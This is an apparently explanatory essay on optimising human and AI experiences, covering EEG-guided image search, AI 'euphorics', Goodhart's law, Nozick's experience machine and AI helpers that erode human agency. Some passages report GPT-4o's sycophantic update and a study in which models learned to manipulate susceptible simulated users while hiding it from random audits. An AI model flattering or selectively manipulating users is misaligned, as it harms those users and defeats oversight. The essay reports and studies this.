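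The machine could go wrong by relying on inaccurate reports. If a climber rates her experience a 9 because she thinks she ought to be having a wonderful time, and the brain measure was calibrated on answers like hers, her rating and the brain measure will agree on the wrong number. A friend who remembers being cold and bored on a mountain might suspect that the rating is too high. The machine could learn from other climbers' reports to flag such ratings, but only if some of those climbers had been honest about how they felt.

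## What happens when a system optimises towards an experience

A system that can measure someone's response can search for whatever scores best. It makes a picture, a video or a reply, measures the response, makes new versions of whatever scored best, and repeats. Researchers have run this loop using brain recordings, mood ratings and the preferences of AI models as the measure. Companies run it on the users of chatbots and social media, where the measure is often a click or a thumbs-up.

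### Pictures and videos aimed at the brain

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) describes such a loop built with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The target is a pattern of activity, such as the one a particular picture produces. The system shows a few pictures, compares the brain's response to each with the target, and then favours the pictures that produced the closest matches and others like them. It can also blend two of the best pictures and have an image generator draw the result.

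Recording a person's EEG for every attempt is slow and costly, so Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on models that predict EEG from a picture. Across models of ten people, similarity to the target rose from an average of 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 at the best step, where 1 is a perfect match.

They then tested ten real people. Each spent a minute memorising a target picture, then looked at other pictures for five seconds at a time and rated how similar each was to the target. The search used only the EEG, not the ratings, but the ratings still rose over ten rounds. The evidence that the EEG score tracked the ratings is weaker, because that analysis left out four of the ten people for poor recordings and the paper gives no threshold for what counted as poor.

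A separate experiment aimed at a feeling and used people's ratings instead of EEG to guide the search. People looked at each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy, and the system searched for pictures that raised the rating. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. Many of the 127 pictures in the pool came from collections made for research on emotion, so the system may have done well partly by showing fewer unpleasant ones. The main results also include no comparison with randomly chosen pictures. Still, of the brain and mood experiments described here, this one comes closest to optimising how people feel, and it relied entirely on what they reported.

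Chen and colleagues used the NeuroVolve method to find what each of eight people's brains responded to, but it can also target regions outside the visual system. They chose the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and made 65 pictures predicted to raise its activity and 65 predicted to lower it. Six new people then viewed these pictures and three sets of photographs in a scanner. The pictures designed to raise activity did so. Those designed to lower it produced a lower average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither set did better than the photographs the researchers' models had picked from a collection of 72,000.

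Most of the pictures that raised amygdala activity showed faces with strong expressions, often toothy smiles. This result largely repeated a known finding, that the amygdala responds to emotional faces. Amygdala activity is also a poor measure of enjoyment, because the region is involved in anxiety and depression too.

Tang and colleagues extended the approach to video with NEvo, but did not test the videos on people. NEvo describes each two-second video as a list of choices, such as the subject, the lighting and the camera movement. It generates 20 candidates, keeps the best 30 per cent, mixes their lists and changes some choices at random. It uses 400 trials to find a good still picture and another 200 to find good movement for it. Predicted responses to the resulting videos matched or exceeded strong predicted responses to real ones, but the same brain model produced both sets of predictions.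 Tang and colleagues accept that their videos may partly reflect that model's biases and that only tests on people can settle the matter.

### Optimising an AI model's preferences

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, applied the loop to language models. It covers 56 models and reports on their "functional wellbeing", meaning that a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad.

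*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's assessment of this and related studies, describes the main measures. The researchers gave a model the transcripts of two conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They used many such choices to calculate a score for each kind of conversation, with zero separating good from bad. Creative work scored 1.32, and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules scored −1.63. The researchers also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7, and gave them a command that would end a conversation to see when they used it.

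The researchers then optimised inputs so that models would choose them in these comparisons, and called the results euphorics. One text mentions sunlight, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea. The optimised images look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. The optimiser used only the models' choices, but the euphorics also raised the models' self-reported happiness and made their replies more positive. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the measures reflect something in common.

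That common factor need not be pleasure. The Center takes no position on whether the models are conscious, and Williams, whose work one of its fellowships partly funded, argues that the evidence doesn't even establish states that function like pleasure. The question about happiness presupposes that the model can be happy, which may prompt it to play the part of a happy person. A model may end an abusive conversation because it has learned that such conversations are inappropriate, and it may report sadness for the same reason. Nobody gave the models a way to prolong a conversation they liked, or to change their own state without changing the conversation, as a person does by taking a painkiller.

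The researchers could predict a model's choices between conversations with 82.9 per cent accuracy from its internal activity before anyone asked it to compare them. Scores calculated from the choices themselves were 84.6 per cent accurate. But a record of preferences would allow the same predictions. Williams points out that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how well she is doing without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. He thinks a study by Gilg and colleagues comes closer, because they changed a model's choices by adjusting an internal signal. Even that shows only that the signal influences choices, and the method had no effect in a larger model.

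The measures aren't equally dependable. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models' stated preferences often matched their behaviour, but that their answers to a well-being questionnaire generally changed when the researchers varied the prompt. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement and proposes three tests for when researchers may attribute such states to a model. It argues from safety, because a model whose work has been rejected repeatedly may behave differently whether or not it feels anything. That is a good reason to study these states, but it doesn't show whether models feel pleasure.

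### Systems that learn from people's reactions

People clearly have experiences, but it is hard to find a signal that improves only when those experiences do. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

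OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users rate a reply when they read it, so a thumbs-up can show that they liked it then but not whether the advice was still good a month later.

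In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues deliberately produced more extreme behaviour by training language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate those users into rating them well. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everybody else properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might well miss this. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment shows that this training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

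A social media feed that ranks posts by what people respond to may not show them what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's feed with one that showed the newest posts. Twitter ranked posts largely by how likely users were to reply to, share or otherwise react to them. This ranking showed users more anger and more hostility towards their political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected.

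Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the feed became less angry, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. Stated preferences also aren't always better evidence than clicks. Someone may say she wants long articles on foreign policy because she would like to be the kind of person who reads them.

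### When the measure parts from the experience

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, thumbs-up ratings were reasonable evidence of a helpful reply until OpenAI trained a model to earn more of them.

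Some of the damage comes from selection alone. Suppose two measures have a straight-line relationship with correlation r. If an optimiser picks an option z standard deviations above average on one measure, its expected score on the other is only r × z standard deviations above average. Williams reports that the choices and the happiness ratings in the AI study had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. A conversation that scored 3 standard deviations above average on choices should therefore score only about 1.4 standard deviations above average on ratings. The choice scores are higher because the top of any list contains options that got there partly by luck or error.

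That calculation covers options like those the researchers had already measured, but a more capable search can find options unlike these, for which the old relationship no longer holds. In contrived tests, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that they also preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. The text may do whatever a good experience does for a language model, only much more strongly, but it is more likely that the optimiser just found words that models choose in comparisons.

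Optimising for a rough proxy can improve things considerably while there are still obvious improvements to make, so Goodhart's law doesn't mean that optimisation always backfires. The people who rated pictures in the MindPilot experiment, for example, presumably did see more pleasant ones. The proxy becomes dangerous when the search continues after the obvious improvements have been made.

### One reading from many causes

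A measure can also fail by treating different experiences as the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that quite different pictures can produce similar EEG responses, so a perfect match to the target wouldn't show that the person had seen anything like the intended picture. The optimised images in the AI study are an odd case of this, because they look like noise to a person, yet a model responds to them as it might to a photograph of kittens.

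In the amygdala experiment, the optimised pictures and the best photographs raised amygdala activity by similar amounts, but their effects differed in 78 of the 378 brain regions that Chen and colleagues compared. The photographs produced more activity in areas involved in movement, bodies and social interaction, perhaps because they showed more people doing things together. A system that measured only the amygdala would score both kinds of picture about the same and miss these differences.

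Where several experiences give the same reading, an optimiser will pick whichever is easiest to produce. On Everest, a machine optimising for a rating of 9 could arrange good weather and the company of an old friend, or add a mild drug to the woman's tea. More measurements would separate some of these cases. A blood test would reveal the drug, for instance, but the machine would then search for something the test missed.

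### Changing the person to suit the measure

The optimiser can change people's tastes as well as what they experience, since their ratings depend on both.

Suppose a system chooses what a woman watches each week and tries to maximise the total of her ratings over ten weeks. At first she rates documentaries 7 and short clips 5. Her taste for documentaries stays the same, but each week of clips raises her rating for them by half a point, up to 9.

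| What the system shows her | Total of her ratings | Total by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 70 | 70 |
| Short clips | 72 | 50 |

A system that picks clips for a viewer can learn to choose ones that change her tastes, because those clips bring higher ratings in the long run. It can do this without being instructed to and without a concept of taste.

This doesn't obviously harm her. By the end she likes the clips more than she ever liked the documentaries, and people often benefit from acquiring new tastes. A teacher who gets a bored student to love opera has done the student a favour. But the teacher can explain why opera is worth the trouble, and the student can disagree. The system doesn't assess whether the clips are any good, and it would have taught her to love opera or slot machines just as readily if they had produced higher ratings.

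Judging the result by her original tastes would rule out changes like this, but it would rule out opera too. The system could ask her in advance which changes she would welcome. It would then have to predict what she would say after thinking it over, and that prediction is another proxy.

### Adopting the measure as a value

People can also do this to themselves. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes how someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts using that version to make her decisions. A man buys a fitness tracker to improve his health and ends up caring about his step count. A scholar who wanted to understand something starts choosing topics that will attract citations.

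Value capture doesn't require an optimiser, though an optimiser makes it worse. If the woman's phone shows her a happiness score every evening, she may start planning her days around it, and a system that raises the score will then seem to be giving her what she wants. Before, if the score rose during a dull week, she could say it was wrong. Once she cares mainly about the score, she is less likely to complain, and the designers lose their best evidence that something is wrong.

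Nguyen's account of games partly explains why metrics are appealing. They make it clear what to do next and whether it worked, which everyday life rarely does. A game player enjoys that clarity for an evening and then drops the goal, but someone captured by a step count can't easily drop it because she now mistakes the count for her health.

### Making flourishing the target

Replacing narrow measures with a broader goal, such as well-being, would not by itself resolve these failures. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2023) discusses proposals to make well-being a main objective for AI systems and identifies four difficulties: modelling well-being in a particular context, assessing it there, designing interventions that improve it, and keeping the system aligned with it over time. Each of the failures above falls under one of these difficulties.

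A broad measure can at least stop a system from neglecting most of a person's life. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), a benchmark for language models, scores their answers on seven dimensions, including relationships, health, and meaning and purpose. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If a person scores 9 for relationships and 1 for purpose, the ordinary average is 5 but the geometric mean is 3. Raising the relationships score to 10 would add less than 0.2 to the geometric mean, while raising the purpose score to 4 would double it. A system with this target therefore does best by improving the lowest score.

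However, the benchmark grades what models write, and good advice about friendship is only a proxy for having friends. A system that followed people for several years could ask about their actual friendships, but it would still depend on their answers and might still change what they expected of a friend. A more comprehensive flourishing score might even be easier to adopt as a value than a step count, because few people think steps are all that matters in life, while the name "flourishing" could lead someone to think that of the score.

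Better measures fix particular faults. A survey a month later would have caught some of the bad advice that a thumbs-up missed, and a system that took account of friendships would be less likely to keep someone scrolling all evening. But once a measure is part of the target, the optimiser is rewarded for exploiting its weaknesses. The number of weaknesses may be finite, and a less capable system might never find the remaining ones. Without an independent check, though, the designers can't tell whether there are still faults they haven't noticed.

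One precaution is to keep some measures out of the optimisation and use them only as checks. Chen and colleagues did this at first, optimising their pictures with one set of brain models and checking them with another. For the amygdala experiment, they then kept the pictures that scored highest with the second set (or lowest, when they wanted less activity), so those models became part of the target too. After that, they needed to scan people's brains to find out whether the pictures worked.

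OpenAI also had a check outside the optimisation loop before it released the GPT-4o update. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model.

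## Whether a perfect experience would be enough

Suppose a system had none of these faults and could give the woman exactly the experience of Everest she wanted, without misreading her or altering her tastes. If she still had a reason to refuse it, something besides how her life feels would have to matter.

### Nozick's machine

In Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a person floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain to give her any experiences she chooses from a large library. Once inside, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs her to stay outside to look after them. Nozick had no objection to a short visit, but in the original version she comes out every two years to choose again, and in the version he published in 1989 she can choose once for the rest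 of her life.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Entering the machine for life would not be best for the person who enters it.
2. If hedonism were true, entering it would be best for her.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The second premise relies on the machine being able to give her more pleasure than any other life could. The argument also threatens theories on which some other mental state matters instead of pleasure, because the machine can supply that state too.

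Nozick gave three reasons why people would refuse. They want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought someone who had spent years in the tank was an "indeterminate blob", neither kind nor brave. Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. The second reason seems overstated. If the machine let the woman decide whether to turn back for an injured climber, we could learn something about her courage from her decision, even though the climber didn't exist.

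Nozick then imagined machines that would make up for what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would turn its user into the sort of person she wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result she would have produced. He found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them. He suspected that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, and that no machine could do this for them.

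Caring about reality gives the woman a reason to refuse a fake climb, but a machine could still aim at contact with reality. If an optimiser's target included it, the tank would score badly, and the optimiser might book her a flight to Nepal so that she could do the real climb.

### What people choose

Researchers have found that people's responses to Nozick's experience machine depend heavily on how the machine is described. Before these studies, most philosophers had thought for decades that Nozick had refuted hedonism.

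De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He told American undergraduates that their lives had been a computer program and asked if they wanted to unplug. He also told some of them what their real lives were like. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students about Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best times there. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, used nearly the same story but made Boris's two possible lives equally happy. In Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), American adults answered for themselves, and some of them imagined that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

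| Study | Who answered | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine or refuse | 16% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in, or leave for a life they know nothing about | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in, or leave for a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in, or leave to be a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
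| Weijers, 2014 | 77 students | For Boris, a happier life in the machine or a real one | 55% |
| Rowland | 81 adults | For Boris, equally happy lives | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 adults | A happier life in a machine or a real one | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 adults | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |

De Brigard suggests that people refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, mentions another example of the bias, in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about a tenth of them swapped, although swapping was free.

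The Monaco result is the most striking, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and glamorous. But with only 24 answers, the true figure among similar students could plausibly be from about 31 to 69 per cent. The prison result shows little about how much people value reality, since almost any theory of well-being allows that a pleasant illusion may be better than prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports only the prison figure, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was.

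De Brigard's students may also have wanted to keep the people they knew, which isn't an irrational attachment to the status quo. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and Weijers's later survey supports it. The share of respondents who would enter a machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when their friends and family had gone into their own machines, even though respondents would meet only enhanced imitations of them. Many respondents seem to have valued staying in reality largely because their friends and family were there.

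In his story about Boris, Weijers tried to remove several distortions at once. He later calculated that clearing up irrelevant details raised the machine's popularity by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and having the stranger spend half his life in each place added 12 more. The last change, which most directly targets status quo bias, therefore accounts for less than a third of the total increase.

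Rowland points out that the people who chose the machine for Boris may still have valued reality but valued his greater pleasure more. When pleasure was equal, 73 of 81 people chose the real life, and only one of those 73 said that it made no difference. But choosing the real life in this version means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, because there is a small chance that reality matters. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much.

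Together, the surveys suggest that most people care about reality but that many would trade it for enough pleasure. Their choice also depends on what they have to give up. In Hindriks and Douven (2018), 29 per cent chose the machine and 53 per cent chose a pill that gives pleasant experiences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who takes the pill feels different but still sees the world around her, so the two choices test different things.

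### What a preference can show

Even if everyone refused the machine, it wouldn't follow that refusing was best for them. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't value it need not be making a mistake. A more careful argument is that people care about reality, and the best explanation is that it is good for them. The surveys weaken this argument because they suggest other explanations, such as status quo bias.

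Bramble thinks Nozick never needed to rely on what people would choose. On his reading, the choice is just a vivid way to get readers to notice that life in the machine wouldn't be best for someone. Nozick wrote that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. If so, what people would choose is irrelevant. But Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, and slightly more than half of respondents chose the machine. The first premise is therefore less obvious than philosophers assumed, at least when the machine offers a much happier life.

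Hedonism could still be false, because someone may think the machine is best for Boris and also think his life there would be better if it were real. The surveys can show that an intuition is less common than philosophers claimed, or that an irrelevant detail influences it, but they can't show which intuition is correct. If virtual reality became so familiar that everyone was happy to enter the machine, that alone wouldn't prove that they lost nothing by entering.

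### How hedonists explain the refusal

Some people refuse because they don't trust the machine, and a hedonist can agree that entering a machine that might break down would be a bad idea. In Weijers's test of the original story, 34 per cent of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the story's conditions, and another 9 per cent disliked having to come out every two years. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people who chose it.

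Other hedonists try to explain why reality seems important even when the machine works perfectly. Matthew Silverstein argues that people learn to want contact with reality because that desire usually makes them happy, and that the desire persists when they imagine a case where it no longer does. Roger Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who valued honesty and real accomplishment were harder to deceive and won more food and status. On either account, the woman could care about reality for its own sake even if it has only ever been valuable to her as a means to other things.

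Bramble replies that this explanation must also cover how people get from wanting contact with reality themselves to judging that it is good for people in general. He also finds it intuitive that the machine isn't best, although he doubts that he wants such contact for its own sake. Similar explanations also apply to pleasure. Evolution presumably made people like sugar and sex because this helped them reproduce, and if such an origin discredits our concern for truth, it may discredit our concern for pleasure too. A hedonist can answer that we know pleasure is good by feeling it, not by inferring it from a desire. That answer gives hedonists a reason to treat pleasure differently, but doesn't show that nothing else is good.

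The view that only experience matters is harder to defend in a case that involves no machine. Nozick imagined a man whose friends secretly mock his art, whose wife has affairs, whose children detest him, and who never suspects any of it. Few parents would want that life for a child. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements distort our view of such comparisons, since a real life may contribute to the world and an illusory one doesn't. That may explain part of the reaction, but even if the man's art would have been worthless either way, it still seems bad for him that his family despises him.

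Fred Feldman offers a compromise called truth-adjusted hedonism. On his view, a pleasure taken in something true adds more to a person's well-being than an otherwise identical pleasure taken in something false. The woman's delight at standing on the summit would count for less if she was in a tank. This lets Feldman reject the second premise of Nozick's argument, but he has to give up the idea that only how life feels matters. A system that optimised for truth-adjusted pleasure would need information about where she was as well as how she felt.

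### Whether a virtual world is an illusion

These arguments mostly assume the machine deceives people. The philosopher David Chalmers argues, in "The Virtual and the Real" (2017) and his book *Reality+* (2022), that virtual worlds don't have to deceive anyone. He thinks virtual objects are real digital objects, made of computational processes that have effects. If the woman pushes a virtual boulder down a slope and it hits her friend's virtual tent, the boulder affects what her friend sees and does next. The boulder isn't physical, but someone who knows she's in virtual reality needn't believe it is.

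Chalmers makes the more surprising claim that if everyone on Earth has always lived in a simulation, they are still right when they say that Everest is a mountain, because their word "mountain" has only ever referred to things in the simulation. If they found out about the simulation, they would learn something odd about what mountains are made of, but mountains would still exist.

This doesn't rescue the woman's implant. She grew up with physical mountains, and the implant gives her a false memory of climbing one. It doesn't fully rescue Nozick's machine either, since a person who enters it forgets that she did. But a shared virtual Everest could avoid both problems if the climbers knew it was virtual. *Contact with reality*, an essay on the thought experiment, says that how much contact someone has with reality depends partly on whether she is in a machine, but also on whether she has real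 company there, how many of her beliefs are false and whether she knows where she is.

The machine needn't write her life in advance either. Bramble suggests that it could improve the options she seems to have and still require her to choose among them, which would meet part of Nozick's demand that we actually do things. In a 2011 version of Weijers's survey, 124 students read that people in the machine made their own decisions, and 60 per cent chose the machine for Boris. In a later version, students read that people in the machine only seemed to make decisions, and 55 per cent chose it. This is a small fall, though the students were different too.

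De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, cites virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life users know that they're online and talk to other people there. Their satisfaction is better evidence for Chalmers's kind of virtual world than for a tank in which someone is alone and believes the simulation is real.

The virtual mountain still wouldn't meet Nozick's demand for a deeper reality, because people would have built it. That may matter to someone who climbs to get away from human things, but it matters less to a chess player, since people invented chess too.

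### One perfect moment, repeated

A perfect experience raises a different problem when a maximiser can choose what comes next. If one experience scores higher than every other, and the total is just the sum of the scores, the best plan is to repeat that experience for ever. Let v(e) be the score of an experience e, and let e* be the one that scores highest. For n moments,

v(e_1) + v(e_2) + ... + v(e_n) ≤ n × v(e*)

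because no moment can score more than e*. Suppose a system has ten hours to fill, and gives 10 points to an hour at the summit at sunrise, 9 to an hour with a friend and 7 to an hour over tea. A day with five sunrises, three conversations and two teas scores 91. Ten sunrises score 100.

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by the wrong goals would contain almost nothing of worth. One of his examples, quoted by the philosopher Carlsmith, is a future of minds that never get bored and so relive one carefully optimised experience for ever. Yudkowsky thought that human value has several parts, such as the capacity for boredom, and that losing just one could ruin the future. His other examples are futures without contact with reality or without consciousness.

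The minds in his example wouldn't object to the repetition, so their future is bad only if variety matters even when nobody misses it. Adding up happiness can also mislead us if the order of experiences matters. Nozick argued that most people would prefer a life in which happiness rises to one in which it falls, even with the same total, and would accept a smaller total to have it rise. Someone who shares that preference has a reason to reject endless repetition while still believing that happiness is all that counts.

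Others think repetition would be fine. The case for making *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, starts from the claim that pleasure is good wherever it occurs. An earlier moment of bliss doesn't make a later one feel any worse, so a trillion identical moments contain a trillion times as much pleasure as one. The comparison with pain makes this argument harder to dismiss. If a machine filled a galaxy with copies of one moment of agony, few people would think the last copy mattered less because it was identical to the others.

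That argument supports the view that hedonium would be worth something, but it doesn't show that hedonium would be better than a galaxy of people with friends, music and mountains, unless pleasure is the only good. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a compromise could set aside the Milky Way for people and use the other galaxies for hedonium. Most people may not want even that compromise. In a study at a Chinese university, K. Inglis (2021) asked people about a future in which machines gave every sentient being constant pure pleasure, with no virtual world, and only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for. But the respondents may have been judging whether it was right to put everyone in such machines rather than whether life inside would be good.

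People who dislike repetition can add variety to the target. In the example, the system could subtract one point from an experience's score for each time it had already happened that day. Ten sunrises would then score only 55, and the best possible day, with four sunrises, four conversations and two teas, would score 77. If the penalty carried over between days, it would eventually make a cup of tea worthless, so it would need to fade. Bostrom, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, compares life after progress has stopped to a kaleidoscope that follows fixed rules but keeps making new patterns.

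This answers the simplest version of Yudkowsky's example, since an optimiser can seek variety once someone has included it in the measure. But it could also change the colour of the sunrise very slightly and count the result as new. If the measure rewarded only the feeling of novelty, the system could show the woman the same sunrise every morning and erase her memory of it every night. The designers would have to say which differences matter, and they might get that wrong.

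Some of Yudkowsky's readers complain that he writes as though people must value games or science, and never the pleasure of them. One planned to ask an AI system to remove the ability to feel bored, which seemed simpler than rearranging the universe to keep a bored mind entertained. Carlsmith says several of his friends approve of repeated bliss or experience machines. Yudkowsky might expect them to change their minds after more thought, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown that people's values would converge in this way. If small differences in a goal matter as much as Yudkowsky says, even two groups of hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each think the other had wasted the universe.

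The complaint is fair, since some people value inner experience for its own sake, and they aren't necessarily confused. But it supports giving those people what they want more clearly than it supports giving the same thing to everyone. A system could give one person endless bliss and another a mountain, and the two would conflict only if one of them wanted to use the whole universe.

### What follows on each theory of well-being

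The theories disagree about the machine, but they disagree even more about a shared virtual world and a repeated moment of bliss.

| Theory | Nozick's machine | A shared virtual world, entered knowingly | One moment of bliss, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Best, if it is the most pleasant life | As good as it feels | Best, if nothing feels better |
| Desire theory | Good for someone who wants only the experience | Good for someone who doesn't need a physical mountain | Good for someone who wants nothing else |
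| Objective-list theory | Lacks knowledge, friends and real achievement | Can include all three | Has pleasure and almost nothing else |

A fourth view is that only experience matters, but that pleasure is just part of it. Kraut (2024) thinks that exploring ideas, feeling loved and having a sense of accomplishment make a life go well. He sees no value in a virtue that never shows up in conscious thought or feeling. On this view, a single repeated moment would be too narrow to make a good life. A machine might still provide a very good life, because it could give someone a sense of accomplishment even if they had accomplished nothing.

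Desire theorists usually say that Nozick's machine is no problem for them, since most people want to live in reality and wouldn't get what they want in the tank. But their theory implies that the minority who want to enter would be better off inside, which many people find hard to believe. The theory is also harder to defend when a machine can change desires. If it made the woman stop wanting to climb Everest and want only the feeling of climbing it, she would get everything she wanted from the implant. A desire theorist who thinks this would be bad for her has to explain why her old desires should count more than her new ones.

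## Whether a person's own agency survives a powerful helper

Nozick worried that his machines would live people's lives for them, and a powerful helper could do the same to someone who never enters one. Agency here means a person's power to steer her own life through her choices. It seems a promising candidate for a human value that remains beyond a helper's reach, because a helper can give the woman on Everest a summit or a feeling but apparently can't steer her life for her.

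### What strong help does to control

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky treats help as someone else pushing a person's future in roughly the direction she is already pushing it. Human helpers leave her plenty to do because they can't predict or control much. A far more intelligent helper might leave her nothing to do. The outcome might stop depending on her choices, or she might trust the help so completely that she stopped using her own strength.

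Yudkowsky's evidence for the loss of strength is informal. He observes that some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never do much, though he accepts that others turn out fine. *The Solved World*, an essay about life under a benevolent superintelligence, cites research finding that people become less motivated when their actions stop making a difference. The essay acknowledges that applying this research to a whole civilisation is a large extrapolation.

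A helper could try to keep people strong by deceiving them, saying it won't help and then stepping in whenever things go badly. Yudkowsky jokes that this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, the former US central bank chairs. A superintelligence might be more convincing, but he also objects that people can want things to be true of the world as well as of their own minds. Someone can want to steer her own life, not just believe that she does, and secret help would deny her that.

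Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* goes further and argues that steering one's own life is part of flourishing, whatever a person wants. It quotes Mill's remark that human nature is like a tree, which has to grow by its own inward forces, and concludes that nobody can optimise flourishing from outside. That seems too strong, since gardeners help trees by watering them. The essay itself allows tools that extend a person's deliberation, as a map does, and objects only to those that replace it.

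### Two ways to make someone a millionaire

Yudkowsky uses money to illustrate the loss of control. In his example, an AI's goal is for a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. On one view, he made 99.975 per cent of the money himself. On another, he determined nothing, because if the AI had predicted that he would do no work, it would have given him the whole million.

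Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives the man a million dollars however much he is going to earn.

| He would earn | Total if the AI makes up the shortfall | Total if the AI gives him $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The unconditional gift is far more generous, but it leaves the man more control, because each dollar he earns still makes him a dollar richer. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that his control depends on how the helper would have acted if he had worked harder or less hard. If so, even very large gifts can leave a person in charge of their life.

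Yudkowsky then supposes that the AI gave the man a million dollars because it had predicted his earnings and wanted him to have exactly $1,999,750. The man gets the same gift and does the same work as before, yet Yudkowsky thinks he may reasonably object, because the AI has again settled the total. If so, he cares how the AI reached its decision as well as what it did. Yudkowsky thinks people can simply want an outside agent not to optimise them too hard.

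A mother who knows that her son will order chips hasn't chosen his dinner, but she has at least partly chosen it if she wants him to eat chips and picks the restaurant because she knows he'll order them there.

### Rules in place of favours

Yudkowsky takes his remedy from the law, where the standard reason for following precedent is that predictable courts let people make contracts and plans. A helper could similarly give people a world with better rules and then leave them to use those rules. He points out that nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people know that gravity doesn't adapt itself to individuals, but that they would pray to a machine that did.

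On Everest, the machine might publish an accurate weather forecast every morning and maintain the ropes for everyone, but never firm up the snow for one climber. The woman could then plan her ascent around help she understood.

One reader objected that the rules people would want are too complicated to work like gravity. A rule that nobody may freeze to death, for example, would need something intelligent to apply it, so people would again be living under its judgement. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict a judge by thinking as the judge does, so a rule can be complicated and still predictable. But he accepted that this gets harder when the judge is much more intelligent than they are. He also rated modern legal systems poorly, because no one person can know all the regulations.

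Fixed rules also raise the question of who chooses them. An optimiser that could foresee the results of every set of rules might choose the one under which the woman becomes a doctor in Leeds. She would live under the same rules as everyone else and make her own decisions, but the optimiser would have chosen their outcome. It could avoid this by choosing rules for general reasons, without checking how they would affect her, or by letting people choose the rules themselves.

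### The climber who begs for rescue

Bostrom's zones without rescue have one very simple rule, that machines don't save anyone. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks what should happen if a climber dying in a crevasse there shouts that she regrets her choice and wants the machines to save her. He thinks people would need to work out some commitment beforehand, perhaps with a safe word, and he wonders whether zones without even a safe word should be legal.

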